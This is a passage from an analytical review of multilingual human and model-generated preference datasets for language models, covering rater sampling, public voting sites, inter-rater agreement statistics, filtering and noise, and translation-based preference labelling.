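| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

In each Community Alignment comparison, a person chooses one response from four. Each choice can yield three preference pairs, one for each rejected response, which makes about 700,000 pairs in total. These pairs provide less information than 700,000 separate judgements would, because each set of three comes from a single decision.

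Raters began with preset prompts. Llama had generated 1,146 of these in English, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. Raters then wrote their own prompts about something important to them, such as work, religion or family, and continued each conversation for two to four turns. The instructions told them to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want, whereas HelpSteer3-Preference had given its raters a fixed order of priorities. Raters also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

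Unusually, ten or more people judged the same four responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see whether they agree, divide into groups or choose almost at random. Disagreement was part of what the researchers wanted to record, whereas most campaigns treat it as a quality problem.

Zhang and colleagues asked a data-labelling company for raters who matched each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, education and ethnicity. Those users are a narrower population than the adults in the survey, and the sample fell short of matching them. People over 55 made up 8% of the Brazilian raters and 4% of the Indian ones, and many in this age group struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men.

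Education was the hardest to balance. In every country, between 74% and 82% of the raters had completed post-secondary education. The project made this worse by requiring explanations in English, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, and by giving its instructions in English. The company paid 28 to 90 dollars an hour, depending on country and education, which was at least 20 times what Pariksha's workers earned.

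A second round of collection in autumn 2025 targeted the groups that the first had missed. Zhang and colleagues also selected the balanced subsets in the table. These come within 5 percentage points of the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, except for over-55s in France and Italy, where the margin is 10 points. The subsets are not balanced for education and include few Brazilians with little schooling, for example. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating them as fully representative.

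Zhang and colleagues say OpenAssistant is the only other open multilingual dataset of human preferences they know of. This leaves out HelpSteer3-Preference, though that dataset's multilingual part is far smaller.

### What five countries can stand for

The dataset's Portuguese judgements come from people living in Brazil and its French judgements from people living in France, so they cannot represent speakers in Angola, Portugal, Senegal or Quebec. A model that learned from Brazilian raters never to mention a *Loja de Cidadão* would give worse answers in Lisbon. Labelling the data "Brazilian Portuguese" instead of "Portuguese" would be more accurate and make the missing varieties easier to notice.

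In India, the project assigned each rater to Hindi or English, whichever the rater knew better. About 26% of these raters were Dravidian, a group that Zhang and colleagues identified partly through language. Many of them presumably grew up speaking Tamil, Telugu or another southern language, so they were judging in a second language. They widen the range of Indian opinion in the data, but they provide no ratings in their first languages.

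Zhang and colleagues also fixed the survey's two value scales before it began. They first ran a pilot with about 200 people per country, who could describe the answer they wanted if none of the options suited them. The two scales stood out in what people wrote. But the pilot used few prompts and an unrepresentative sample, and participants in the main survey could only choose from the answers offered. Someone who picked the traditional answer because it was warmer or more practical still counted as traditional. Zhang and colleagues say they meant the scales only to expose a failure, since preference data that misses even these broad differences will probably miss finer ones.

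The survey had even less to do with language itself, because all its responses were professional translations from English. A preference for natural Hindi over stilted Hindi therefore had little chance to show. The released dataset has a similar weakness because every candidate response came from Llama 3.3 70B. If that model's Hindi has a persistent fault, all four candidates are likely to share it, and then no choice among them can train another model to avoid it. A multilingual project could reasonably combine negatively correlated sampling, which varies the values in a set of responses, with a mix of models, which varies the quality of the language.

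### compar:IA

Visitors to public voting sites choose their own prompts and languages. The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened one such site in October 2024, and *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Visitors don't need an account. They tick a box to allow reuse of the data, then type any prompt. Two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation, react to individual messages and vote for the better model overall. After the vote, the site names the models and estimates how much energy each one used.

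Hiding the models' names stops their reputations from swaying the vote, but Termignon and colleagues note that voters may still favour longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers, and that some may not read both answers before voting.

By 7 February 2026, the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, although Termignon and colleagues in one place give the second figure as the total for votes and message reactions combined. French made up 89% of the prompts and English 9%. No other language reached 1%. Latin had 259 prompts, slightly more than Portuguese, with 234. Homework may explain Latin's rank, since schools and universities use the site widely, and science and education are the two largest topics. The share from schools may well rise, because PIX, a national digital-skills platform, has built compar:IA into its AI lessons. The site's developers expected more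 than 1.5 million students to use it that way in 2026.

Before publication, a language model checks every conversation for personal data. If it finds any, the whole conversation and its votes are left out. This removes about 5% of conversations. Blanking out names and numbers would keep more data, but Termignon and colleagues consider the risk of missing something too great. The rule probably affects some uses more than others, since requests to improve a CV or answer a letter from the tax office often contain personal data and questions about photosynthesis almost never do.

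Licence terms further reduce the data available for training. The French government publishes the data under an open licence, but developers may use the responses of proprietary models, and of some models with downloadable weights, only for analysis and evaluation. Of the 104 models on the site in February 2026, 29 were proprietary. If the site had paired all 104 evenly, about 48% of comparisons would have involved at least one proprietary model. The prompts don't come from a model, so a developer could still collect new responses to them and pay for new judgements.

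There is little evidence that the data has been reused. The site's team surveyed people who had requested it, and 25 replied. Eight of them (32%) mentioned model training.

The site has since added more models. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, updated on 16 June 2026, ranks 112 of them with the Bradley–Terry model. The models' vote totals add up to about 293,000, but each comparison involves two models, so the ranking seems to rest on roughly 147,000 comparisons, well below the headline count. Two models from the French company Mistral came second and third, and the best OpenAI model came 18th. Voters did not know which model was which, so loyalty to a French company is unlikely to explain the result. The ranking could reflect better French, but also a style that these voters like. compar:IA presents it as a record of its users' subjective preferences, not of factual accuracy.

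### The Arena release

The best-known voting site, Arena, was previously called LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena. It uses the same kind of blind comparison, and compar:IA's first version borrowed its code. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced a public release of 140,000 conversations, with an analysis of data from 17 April to 25 July 2025. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, who used the release to help train a model judge, report that it contains 126 languages:

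| compar:IA prompts | Share | Arena release | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 89.1% | English | 52% |
| English | 8.6% | Polish | 10% |
| Spanish | 0.6% | Russian | 7% |
| Danish | 0.3% | Chinese | 5% |
| All others | 1.4% | The other 122 languages | 26% |

The release is a rich source for a few languages. About 14,000 of its conversations, or ten per cent, are in Polish, which is some 80 times the number of Polish samples in HelpSteer3-Preference. The other 122 languages have about 36,000 conversations between them, an average of nearly 300 each.

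Arena's examples are almost certainly spread very unevenly across languages. Anugraha and colleagues kept 20,440 of them, in 72 languages, for their training data. Of these, 15,426 were in eight well-resourced languages, and 33 were in the 21 languages with the fewest resources. The full release may be somewhat less uneven, because they kept only examples that a large model judged correctly under several conditions, including when it had to reason in the language of the prompt. This test probably removed a larger share of the examples in small languages.

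Arena has since grown, reporting more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in June 2026. The 140,000 conversations equal about 0.2% of that number of votes. Termignon and colleagues point out that voting sites often publish only part of what they collect, so the largest store of multilingual votes is mostly useful to Arena and those it works with. In 2026, Arena also launched a leaderboard that considers factual accuracy as well as votes. Voters have trouble checking many facts, in Polish as much as in English.

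### Why an open site does not become balanced

LMArena presented its anonymous contests and changing pool of users as a way to reduce bias and reflect diverse real-world uses. Anonymity does reduce one bias, but people still decide for themselves whether to vote, and those who do differ from those who don't. This self-selection affects both the balance between languages and the opinions recorded within each language.

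The number of votes in a language is the product of three quantities:

votes = speakers × share of speakers who vote × votes per voter

The Arena release has twice as many conversations in Polish as in Chinese, although Polish has about 40 million speakers and Chinese more than a billion. Polish speakers must therefore have contributed at least 50 times as much per person. Nobody planned this, but a site can become popular in one country through a news story or an online forum. People in China also have popular chatbots of their own and may find foreign sites hard to reach. OpenAssistant's large Spanish share similarly came from publicity by well-known figures.

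Opening a site to every language does little to correct the imbalance between languages, because people still have to hear of the site, want to use it and believe that it works in their language. Many also have a reason to write in English, because models often answer better in it. compar:IA accepts prompts in any language, but nearly all of them are in French or English. Growth does not correct the imbalance either. If the Arena release doubled in size with the same shares, English's lead over Polish would grow from about 59,000 conversations to 118,000, while a language with two conversations would have four.

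Collecting more votes within a language doesn't correct the bias from an unrepresentative mix of voters. Suppose that students make up 20% of a language's speakers but 80% of a site's voters. If 80% of students and 40% of everyone else prefer response A, then A would get 48% of the vote among all speakers but 72% on the site. More votes from the same mix of people would make the 72% more precise without bringing it closer to 48%.

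compar:IA doesn't collect its visitors' age, education or occupation, so its votes can't be weighted to correct the balance if, for example, too many voters are students. Termignon and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for easy access and privacy, and are considering adding optional questions. Even then, weighting would correct only for the traits those questions cover. Visitors also tend to be people who are already interested in AI, which is harder to adjust for.

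Volunteers write their own prompts, which is an advantage over a national sample. YouGov's participants judged answers to questions from a list of 60. compar:IA's visitors have asked hundreds of thousands of questions, and fewer than 6% of their queries used the site's suggested prompts. Still, some visitors come to test the models. Termignon and colleagues expect the prompts to be shorter and simpler than in ordinary use, perhaps with too many questions about French culture, and few about confidential work, since the site warns that it may publish everything.

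### Sites for smaller languages

compar:IA's answer to the imbalance is to open versions for particular countries, starting with Denmark. The aim is to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. The project began adapting its interface in November 2025, the month in which the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025) added it to its register of open public technology. The register lists five interface languages: French, English, Danish, Swedish and Lithuanian. The home page of compar:IA names Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania as pilot countries, and displays 226,277 votes towards a goal of 300,000.

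The Danish version, ai-arenaen.dk, is already running. According to DataEthics.eu, it has the support of Denmark's digitisation agency and offers 35 models, including the Danish chat.dk. By February 2026, compar:IA had 1,240 prompts in Danish, slightly more than in German, which has over 15 times as many speakers. Judging by this count, local promotion can change which languages people use on a site, though Danish was still well short of the target.

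This approach depends on having a partner, because the site expands through agreements between France and individual countries. Termignon and colleagues describe shared governance as a goal for later. Danish has a state agency to promote the site and several models that write Danish well, but many languages of Africa and South Asia have neither. The code is open, so a university or a group such as Masakhane could run its own version, but it would have to find voters and pay for every response the models write.

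## Measuring and assuring the quality of human judgements

To find out how far they can trust the judgements they collect, projects usually have several people judge the same pair of responses and measure how often they agree. Public voting sites can rarely do this because each visitor votes on their own conversation. Paid campaigns can, and they usually publish the result as a single number that is easy to misread.

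### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who choose between A and B by flipping coins will still agree about half the time. An agreement coefficient corrects for this:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more often than chance would produce.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of Portuguese responses. They both choose A on 38 pairs and B on another 38. They disagree on the other 24, and each rater picks A on 12 of those. Observed agreement is 0.76. Each rater chose A half the time, so by chance they would both choose A on 25% of pairs and B on another 25%, for an expected agreement of 0.50. The chance-corrected coefficient is (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.52.

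Now suppose they both choose A on 68 pairs, both choose B on 8, and again disagree on the other 24, each choosing A on half of them. Observed agreement is still 0.76, but each rater now chooses A 80% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the coefficient drops to 0.25. Choices could become this skewed if the stronger model's response always appeared first, which randomising the order prevents.

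The coefficients in common use differ in how many raters they allow and what counts as disagreement:

- Cohen's kappa compares two raters and works out chance agreement from how often each of them used each option. The weighted version also counts how far apart two verdicts are. With quadratic weights, the cost is the square of the distance, so verdicts one point apart cost 1 and verdicts six points apart cost 36.
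- Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters. It treats the options as unordered, so "tie" against "A" counts as much as "B" against "A".
- Krippendorff's alpha also allows any number of raters, copes with missing ratings, and can treat the options either as unordered or as points on a scale.

*Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that three earlier studies in its field used Cohen's kappa where Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha might have suited their larger groups of raters better. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA deliberately chose Cohen's kappa for HelpSteer2, an English-only predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, explaining that few of their roughly 1,000 raters had judged the same sets of items. That is a weak reason to avoid Krippendorff's alpha, which doesn't require every rater to judge every item.

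### Three figures that can't be ranked

| | HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | MENLO | Pariksha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.857 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Coefficient | Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss' kappa |
| What raters gave | One of six grades of preference | A grade from 1 to 5 for each response | First, second or tie |
| Filter for disagreement | Yes | None described | None described |

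Whitehouse and colleagues list MENLO's agreement of 0.84 and Pariksha's 0.54 in the same column of a table and say that MENLO reaches higher agreement than earlier work. However, MENLO's figure measures agreement on grades and Pariksha's measures agreement on preferences, so the gap doesn't show that Pariksha's workers were careless. If one MENLO rater gives two responses 4 and 3 and another gives them 3 and 4, they are only one point apart on each response, but Fleiss' kappa would count their preferences as complete disagreement.

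Papers differ on what counts as strong agreement. Watts and colleagues say that a kappa above 0.45 generally does, while Wang and colleagues use "strong" for values above 0.8.

MENLO's alpha of 0.84 is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Whitehouse and colleagues report that 80% of pairs of grades for the same response were within one point of each other, so 20% were at least two points apart. The grades had a standard deviation of 1.2. With those numbers, an alpha based on squared differences could be at most about 0.72. The 0.84 may come from a cleaner set of grades or another measure of distance.

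### The HelpSteer3 filter on one item

HelpSteer3-Preference codes each verdict from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Each item has three to five verdicts. Wang and colleagues drop the item if anyone chose "neither response is valid". Otherwise they keep the three verdicts closest to one another. If those three are more than two points apart, they drop the item; if not, they round their average to a whole number.

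Suppose five people judge a pair of Korean responses and give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest verdicts are 1, 2 and 2. Their average, 1.67, rounds to 2, so the dataset records that the second response is better. This discards the verdicts of two raters who clearly preferred the first response, and it reduces the average squared difference between two raters from 11 to 0.67.

If only three people had judged the pair and given −2, 1 and 2, the filter would have removed it. It would keep a pair rated −1, 1 and 1, because those ratings differ by two points, the most it allows. Annotators who disagree about the winner can therefore pass the filter only if each side rates its choice "slightly better". The ratings −1, 1 and 1 average 0.33, which rounds to a tie. The release includes ties, but Wang and colleagues don't use them to train reward models.

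This filtering guarantees a fairly high weighted kappa. If the raters on every remaining item disagreed as much as the filter allows, the average squared difference between their verdicts would be 2.67. Given the spread of preferences in the multilingual part, the average squared difference between two verdicts picked at random would be about 7.6. Weighted kappa would still be 1 − 2.67/7.6, or about 0.65. If raters could only choose between A and B, keeping the closest three of five verdicts would produce perfect agreement even if they flipped coins, since at least three of the five must match.

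In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, kept the three closest ratings out of up to five, and had the vendor remove raters who were untrusted or often disagreed with others. It rose to 0.791 when they dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining raters were still more than two points apart. Together, these steps removed about half of the annotations. The first increase reflects both better judging and the removal of disagreement, so the figures can't show how much the clearer guidelines helped.

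Filtering may still be sensible for training, since a reward model can learn more easily from clear cases. But the 0.857 covers only the verdicts that survived filtering, so a developer can't use it to predict how often two newly hired Korean raters would agree.

### Controls on raters

Other controls begin before raters judge any real items. Whitehouse and colleagues gave more than 1,000 prospective raters a screening test. The project's expert raters also supplied gold answers for some items, which are grades that the project treats as correct and uses as the labels in its experiments. This is reasonable for grammar but riskier for local humour or politeness, where one expert's taste can become the standard for a whole country.

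MENLO's pilot suggests that clearer prompts and guidelines help, though not everywhere. For localised tone, the share of pairs of grades within one point of each other changed as follows:

| Language | Pilot | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| German | 74% | 92% |
| Hindi | 74% | 92% |
| Bengali | 75% | 84% |
| Russian | 71% | 79% |
| Italian | 79% | 71% |
| All five | 75% | 84% |

Anyone who saw only the last row would miss that agreement in Italian had fallen.

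Zhang and colleagues trained all their raters for Community Alignment, gave them attention tests and had people audit the written explanations. An attention test is typically an item with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a sensible response and gibberish. It catches raters who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully and don't know, for example, that the tax rule in one response is out of date.

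Written reasons can reveal that kind of gap if they contain enough detail. The reasons in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference average 144 characters, compared with 215 for the whole dataset, and they less often contain words linked to correctness or clarity. Having to write in English may have discouraged longer explanations. Because the reasons are in English, one reviewer can check whether they match the choices across 13 languages, but a reviewer who doesn't read Vietnamese can't tell whether a complaint about the Vietnamese is justified. Pariksha's spoken explanations are probably easier for workers to give but harder for an outside team to audit.

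Repeating a pair of responses with their order flipped tests whether a verdict depends on position. In Pariksha, the human verdict stayed the same on more than 90% of such pairs on average. This test would detect an annotator who always picks the first response, but not one who always picks "tie".

Consistent verdicts can also share a bias. Watts and colleagues found that workers slightly favoured longer responses, and that this preference generally grew with the difference in length until the difference passed 100 words. HelpSteer3-Preference instead told raters to slightly prefer the shorter of two responses they considered tied. Such a rule raises agreement because everyone breaks ties in the same direction, but it does so by adding the project's preference for brevity to the data.

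### Removing raters who disagree

Projects often use agreement between raters to find bad ones. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two datasets that still included known spammers, people whose answers had failed earlier quality checks. One dataset had 123 raters labelling potentially harmful conversations, and the other had 207 crowdworkers answering questions about their work. The researchers scored each rater in several ways, including by average Cohen's kappa with the other raters, and removed those with the lowest scores.

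The spammer-detection methods often removed people with minority opinions and left spammers in. On the crowdworker survey, no method identified spammers more accurately than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average answers further from those of the genuine raters. Most spammers looked statistically like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A rater who always gives the most common answer can agree with others quite well.

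Neither dataset contains preference judgements, so the 5% limit may not apply exactly to preference data, but the danger probably does. If a project hires mostly young people from Jakarta to judge Indonesian, an older rater from Sumatra could get a low agreement score by judging honestly. Failing a screening test or contradicting gold answers to factual questions is a safer reason to dismiss a rater than low agreement on tone.

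### The vendor effect

Translated's multilingual raters gave more hedged verdicts than Scale AI's English ones, which could reflect either the vendor or easier prompts. Wang and colleagues also compare their data with HelpSteer2-Preference, which has preference verdicts for the HelpSteer2 responses. This allows a partial test, since Scale AI also supplied HelpSteer2's raters:

| Data | Source of most prompts | Vendor | Most common verdicts | Standard deviation |
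|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, general and science | WildChat | Scale AI | Clear preference either way | 2.04–2.06 |
| English, code | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Clear preference either way | 1.92 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Close to a tie | 1.72 |
| Multilingual | ShareGPT | Translated | Close to a tie | 1.70 |

Scale AI's raters also hedged in HelpSteer2-Preference, which counts against the vendor explanation. The raters of the code data did not hedge even though its prompts also came from ShareGPT, so the prompts may not be the cause either. Neither comparison is conclusive, because HelpSteer2's responses came from other models and code differs from ordinary conversation. A direct test would have both vendors judge the same few hundred Korean pairs. Without one, we cannot tell whether the hedging reflects the languages, the prompts or the vendor.

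Hedging also affects the agreement figures. Weighted kappa compares disagreement with the overall spread of verdicts, and the multilingual verdicts are less spread out. The multilingual part can therefore have a lower kappa (0.857, against about 0.894 to 0.897 for the English parts) without its raters disagreeing more. Multiplying twice the squared standard deviation by 1 minus kappa roughly estimates the average squared difference between two raters of the same item. The estimate is 0.83 for the multilingual part, and 0.87, 0.90 and 0.76 for the English general, science and code parts. By this measure, the multilingual raters disagreed with one another about as much as the English ones.

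The strength of raters' verdicts also affects training. Wang and colleagues trained their reward models with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that gives stronger preferences more weight, so a "better" counts twice as much as a "slightly better". If one firm's raters habitually say "slightly", the languages they rate will have less influence on a model trained on the pooled data, even if the responses differ in quality as much as those in other languages.

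### What noise costs

Suppose each judgement is right with probability 0.8 and errors are independent. With three raters, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five raters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

Assuming that raters make mistakes independently is optimistic. If all three raters of the Brazilian identity-card question lived in Lisbon, they might all make the same mistake, and their majority vote would then be no more accurate than one rater's judgement.

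Random errors also increase the number of judgements a project needs. Suppose a share p of Thai speakers prefer one model's responses, and a share e of the labels flip at random. The share of labels favouring that model will then be:

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

A true preference of 60% looks like 58% if a tenth of the labels are wrong, and like 54% if three tenths are. The gap from 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the random variation from sampling stays about the same. Since precision improves with the square root of the number of judgements, the number needed for a given precision grows by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)²:

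| Labels flipped | Growth in judgements needed | To match 1,000 clean judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 1,235 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1,563 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 2,778 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 6,250 |
| 40% | 25 times | 25,000 |

At Pariksha's rate of about 0.12 dollars per judgement, collecting the same information would cost about 190 dollars in wages with a 10% error rate and 750 dollars with a 30% error rate. This increase is modest, but a small language may not have enough raters to produce four times as many judgements.

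The formula also helps decide whether to have several people judge each pair. With an error rate of 20%, 3,000 pairs judged once are equivalent to about 1,080 clean judgements. Using the same 3,000 judgements to label 1,000 pairs by a majority of three is equivalent to only about 630. For training data, one judgement per pair can therefore be the better choice if prompts and responses are cheap. But a project without any overlap between raters can't measure their agreement, so it may never discover that its error rate is 20%. It could have several people judge a random part of the data and one person judge each remaining pair. This reasoning doesn't carry over to test sets, where each individual label should be right.

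The formula covers random errors only, not a shared bias such as a preference for long responses.

There is some evidence that careful collection can make up for a smaller dataset. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs, scored 88.8% on RewardBench, an English test. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, an older dataset more than ten times the size. Wang and colleagues credit the quality of their data and a training method that uses detailed ratings. The responses in HelpSteer2 also came from newer models, so better rating alone can't account for the gain.

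### Error and taste

Some disagreement between raters reflects differences in taste, which a dataset ought to keep. One French speaker may like a chatbot that says *tu*, and another may find it rude. A 70–30 split in the labels doesn't show whether some raters prefer *vous* or everyone sometimes clicks the wrong button. Averaging the labels helps correct for wrong clicks, but it also hides the preferences of raters who favor *vous*.

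Wang and colleagues allowed ratings in HelpSteer2 to differ by up to two points, partly because raters can disagree for subjective reasons without misunderstanding the task. HelpSteer3-Preference's filter still doesn't distinguish between items that may be too subjective and items where raters may have missed something; it excludes both.

The causes of disagreement are very hard to separate with only three raters. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four raters, on the grounds that a single dissent among three may be a wrong click. If each rater makes a random mistake 1% of the time, for example, about 3% of three-rater items will have one mistake and only 0.03% will have two. HelpSteer2, one of the datasets the study uses, brought in extra raters when the first three disagreed strongly, so the four-rater minimum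 probably selects its more contentious items.

Having ten raters makes it much easier to tell mistakes from real disagreement, and Community Alignment has that many for some of its prompts. If all ten preferred the same one of two responses but each chose the other by mistake 10% of the time, four or more would choose the other on only about 1% of items. Frequent 6–4 splits would therefore suggest that raters' tastes differ or that the question is unclear. Asking the same raters again would also help, since they will usually repeat a preference but not a mistake.

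Majority rules can also favour one variety of a language over another. In the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, raters in Brazil outnumbered those in Portugal by about five to two. If the project drew three raters at random from these two groups, raters in Brazil would be in the majority on about 80% of items, though they make up 71% of the raters. Where the two groups disagreed, the labels would over-represent the preferences of raters in Brazil, and keeping only the verdicts closest to one another would hide the disagreement.

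### Why agreement should be reported per language

A single agreement figure for many languages mostly reflects the languages with the most samples. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference. If the overall kappa behaved like a weighted average, it would still be 0.857 with a kappa of 0.50 for Indonesian and 0.865 for the other languages. Wang and colleagues report only the overall kappa, so a developer who wants the Indonesian samples can't tell how good they are.

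Whitehouse and colleagues report alpha for each variety and dimension. The averages range from 0.79 in Czech, Russian and European Spanish to 0.85 in Gujarati and Kenyan Swahili. Models may write more uneven Swahili than Russian, which would make good and bad responses easier to tell apart and raise alpha, so the higher Swahili average does not show that Swahili raters are more careful. The opposite happened with coherence in HelpSteer2, where nearly all responses were coherent. Raters had little to distinguish, and kappa was only 0.428 even after filtering.

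Agreement also varies with the subject of the prompts and the quality being rated. In Pariksha, Fleiss' kappa was 0.57 on health and finance questions and 0.50 on cultural ones. In MENLO, alpha for Australian English was 0.89 for tone and 0.73 for fluency, a larger gap than between the average alphas of any two varieties.

A project would need to publish the raw agreement and the spread of verdicts for each language, before and after any filtering, for readers to interpret such figures. It would also need to report how many items more than one person judged. That number is often small, which makes kappa less precise. For the two raters who agreed on 76 of 100 Portuguese pairs, the kappa of 0.52 has a margin of error of about 0.17.

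## Preference data generated by models

A developer who uses a model instead of human raters can produce as many preference pairs in Kannada as in Russian. This makes it easy to cover many languages evenly, but the quality of the pairs depends heavily on where the judgments come from and is harder to check. A model can make the same wrong judgment every time, and a project can release thousands of Kannada pairs that no Kannada speaker has read.

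### Okapi

An early attempt at this came from the University of Oregon and Adobe Research. Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Okapi*, produced rankings in 26 languages besides English, from German and Chinese to Nepali and Kannada. The pipeline had five steps:

1. The researchers took 52,000 English instructions from an existing collection, Alpaca, and had a model write another 106,000 in the same style.
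2. ChatGPT translated all 158,000 instructions, with their example answers, into each language.
3. For each language, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, BLOOM or LLaMA, on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. The fine-tuned model then wrote four responses to each of 42,000 other instructions.
4. ChatGPT translated each instruction and its four responses back into English.
5. In the same conversation, ChatGPT ranked the English versions from 1 to 4 for correctness, coherence and naturalness. It could not give ties.

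The preference data consists of ChatGPT's rankings of its own English translations of the responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so each language has up to 252,000 pairs. Bengali has as many pairs as Russian, even though OpenAssistant has only 82 messages in Bengali.

Lai and colleagues ranked responses in English because ChatGPT worked best in English. This makes sense for judging correctness, but much less for judging naturalness. If ChatGPT translated the Portuguese *fazer um compromisso* as "make an appointment", it would correct the mistake before the ranking, and the response would not be ranked lower for its poor Portuguese.

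The gains from training on these rankings were small. On translated school science questions, BLOOM averaged 28.2% before fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on example answers alone, and 30.0% after training on the rankings as well. In the seven languages with the least web text, the model trained on rankings averaged 25.6%, close to the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. On a test of professional knowledge, it scored 26.9%, slightly below the original BLOOM.

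By 2024, Dang and colleagues noted that some multilingual models trained without any preference optimisation, including Cohere's Aya 23 8B, did better than Okapi's. They suspect that Okapi's heavy use of translation held its models back, and they also note that Okapi trained a separate model for each language, whereas they trained one model on many. The quality of the starting models probably mattered at least as much. A model that scores barely above chance in Telugu is likely to write four poor Telugu responses, and ranking those teaches it little about how to write a good one.

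The data has stayed in use longer than the models. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) uses 12,000 samples per language from it for DPO.

### Direct answers against translated ones

Dang and colleagues wanted pairs that would steer a model away from translationese:

1. NLLB 3.3B, a translation model, translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT into 22 other languages.
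2. Command, a Cohere model that works mainly in English, answered the English prompts. Machine translation then put its answers into the other 22 languages.
3. Command R+, a Cohere model trained for multilingual use, answered each translated prompt directly in that language.
4. Cohere's reward model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one became the preferred response.

The largest training set had 10,000 prompts in each of the 23 languages. The reward model's scores determined which answer in each pair was preferred, and the translated answer lost 91% of the time. Someone who knew which answers were translations could therefore reproduce about 91% of the labels by always choosing the other answer, without reading either one.

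This also makes it harder to tell how good the reward model is. Dang and colleagues report that its rankings matched GPT-4 Turbo's on 87.3% of a separate set of response pairs from Command and Command R+. If the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo each ranked Command R+ higher in 91% of those pairs, they would agree on about 84% by chance, and the agreement coefficient would be only about 0.22. The paper does not give the figures needed to check this.

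Preference labels that mostly reflect whether a response was translated can still be useful. If the rejected responses share literally translated idioms and English word order, DPO reduces the probability of both across thousands of prompts, and no human has to mark each fault. A model that learned these patterns from translated training data may lose some of them.

These pairs are much less effective for teaching a model to choose between two natural answers. In the invented example from São Paulo, correct advice in poor Portuguese was preferred to fluent but wrong advice. A label based on translation would reverse that preference if the correct answer was the translated one. Training on these pairs also can't correct an error that Command R+ makes consistently, because its answer is nearly always labeled the better one.

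To find out how much of the 91% is due to translation, a developer could have Command R+ answer each prompt twice, once directly in the target language and once in English, and translate the English answer. Both answers would come from the same model.

The labels' weaknesses mainly affect DPO. RLOO uses a reward model to score newly written answers, so it depends on whether that model rates good Turkish above bad, not on how often the translated answer lost.

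Other developers may not be able to copy the pipeline exactly, because Cohere's terms prohibit training on its models' output. Dang and colleagues needed a special exception, even though all six worked for Cohere or its research lab. They also warn that ShareGPT's prompts over-represent Western users, which translation does not change.

### Language-imbalance-driven rewarding

The opposite label can work too. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, started from the observation that many models answer better in English than in other languages. Their method uses that gap as the preference signal:

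1. Google Translate puts 1,000 English prompts into each of the other languages.
2. The model being trained, Llama 3 8B Instruct in the main experiment, answers every prompt in every language.
3. The same model translates its English answer into the other languages. It also translates one of its non-English answers, chosen at random, into English.
4. A fixed rule labels the pairs. In Spanish, the answer translated from English is preferred to the answer written in Spanish. In English, the original English answer is preferred to the translated one.
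5. The model trains on these pairs with a version of DPO, and the process repeats with the new model.

Nothing compares the two answers before they get their labels. To check the rule, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 0 to 10 and judge 100 pairs in each language:

| Language | Grade of direct answers | Grade of answers translated from English | Labels that GPT-4 agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
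| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 57% |
| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 | 57% |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 60% |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 70% |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 74% |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 79% |

With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the Spanish and Italian labels may be no better than chance. The rule works best in the languages where the model is weakest. Llama 3 often answered Russian and Japanese prompts in another language, which helps explain the very low grades. In those cases, the pair mainly trains the model to reply in the user's language. This is useful, but a simple language detector could provide the same label.

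After two rounds, the model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo across five languages rose from 14.7% to 22.2%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Russian gained the most, from 7.8% to 19.3%, and Spanish gained only about three points. English rose from 24.9% to 34.1%, apparently because the model learned to avoid the faults in its weaker translated answers. When Yang and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the translated English answers, without any rejected responses, the average reached only 18.3% and English got worse.

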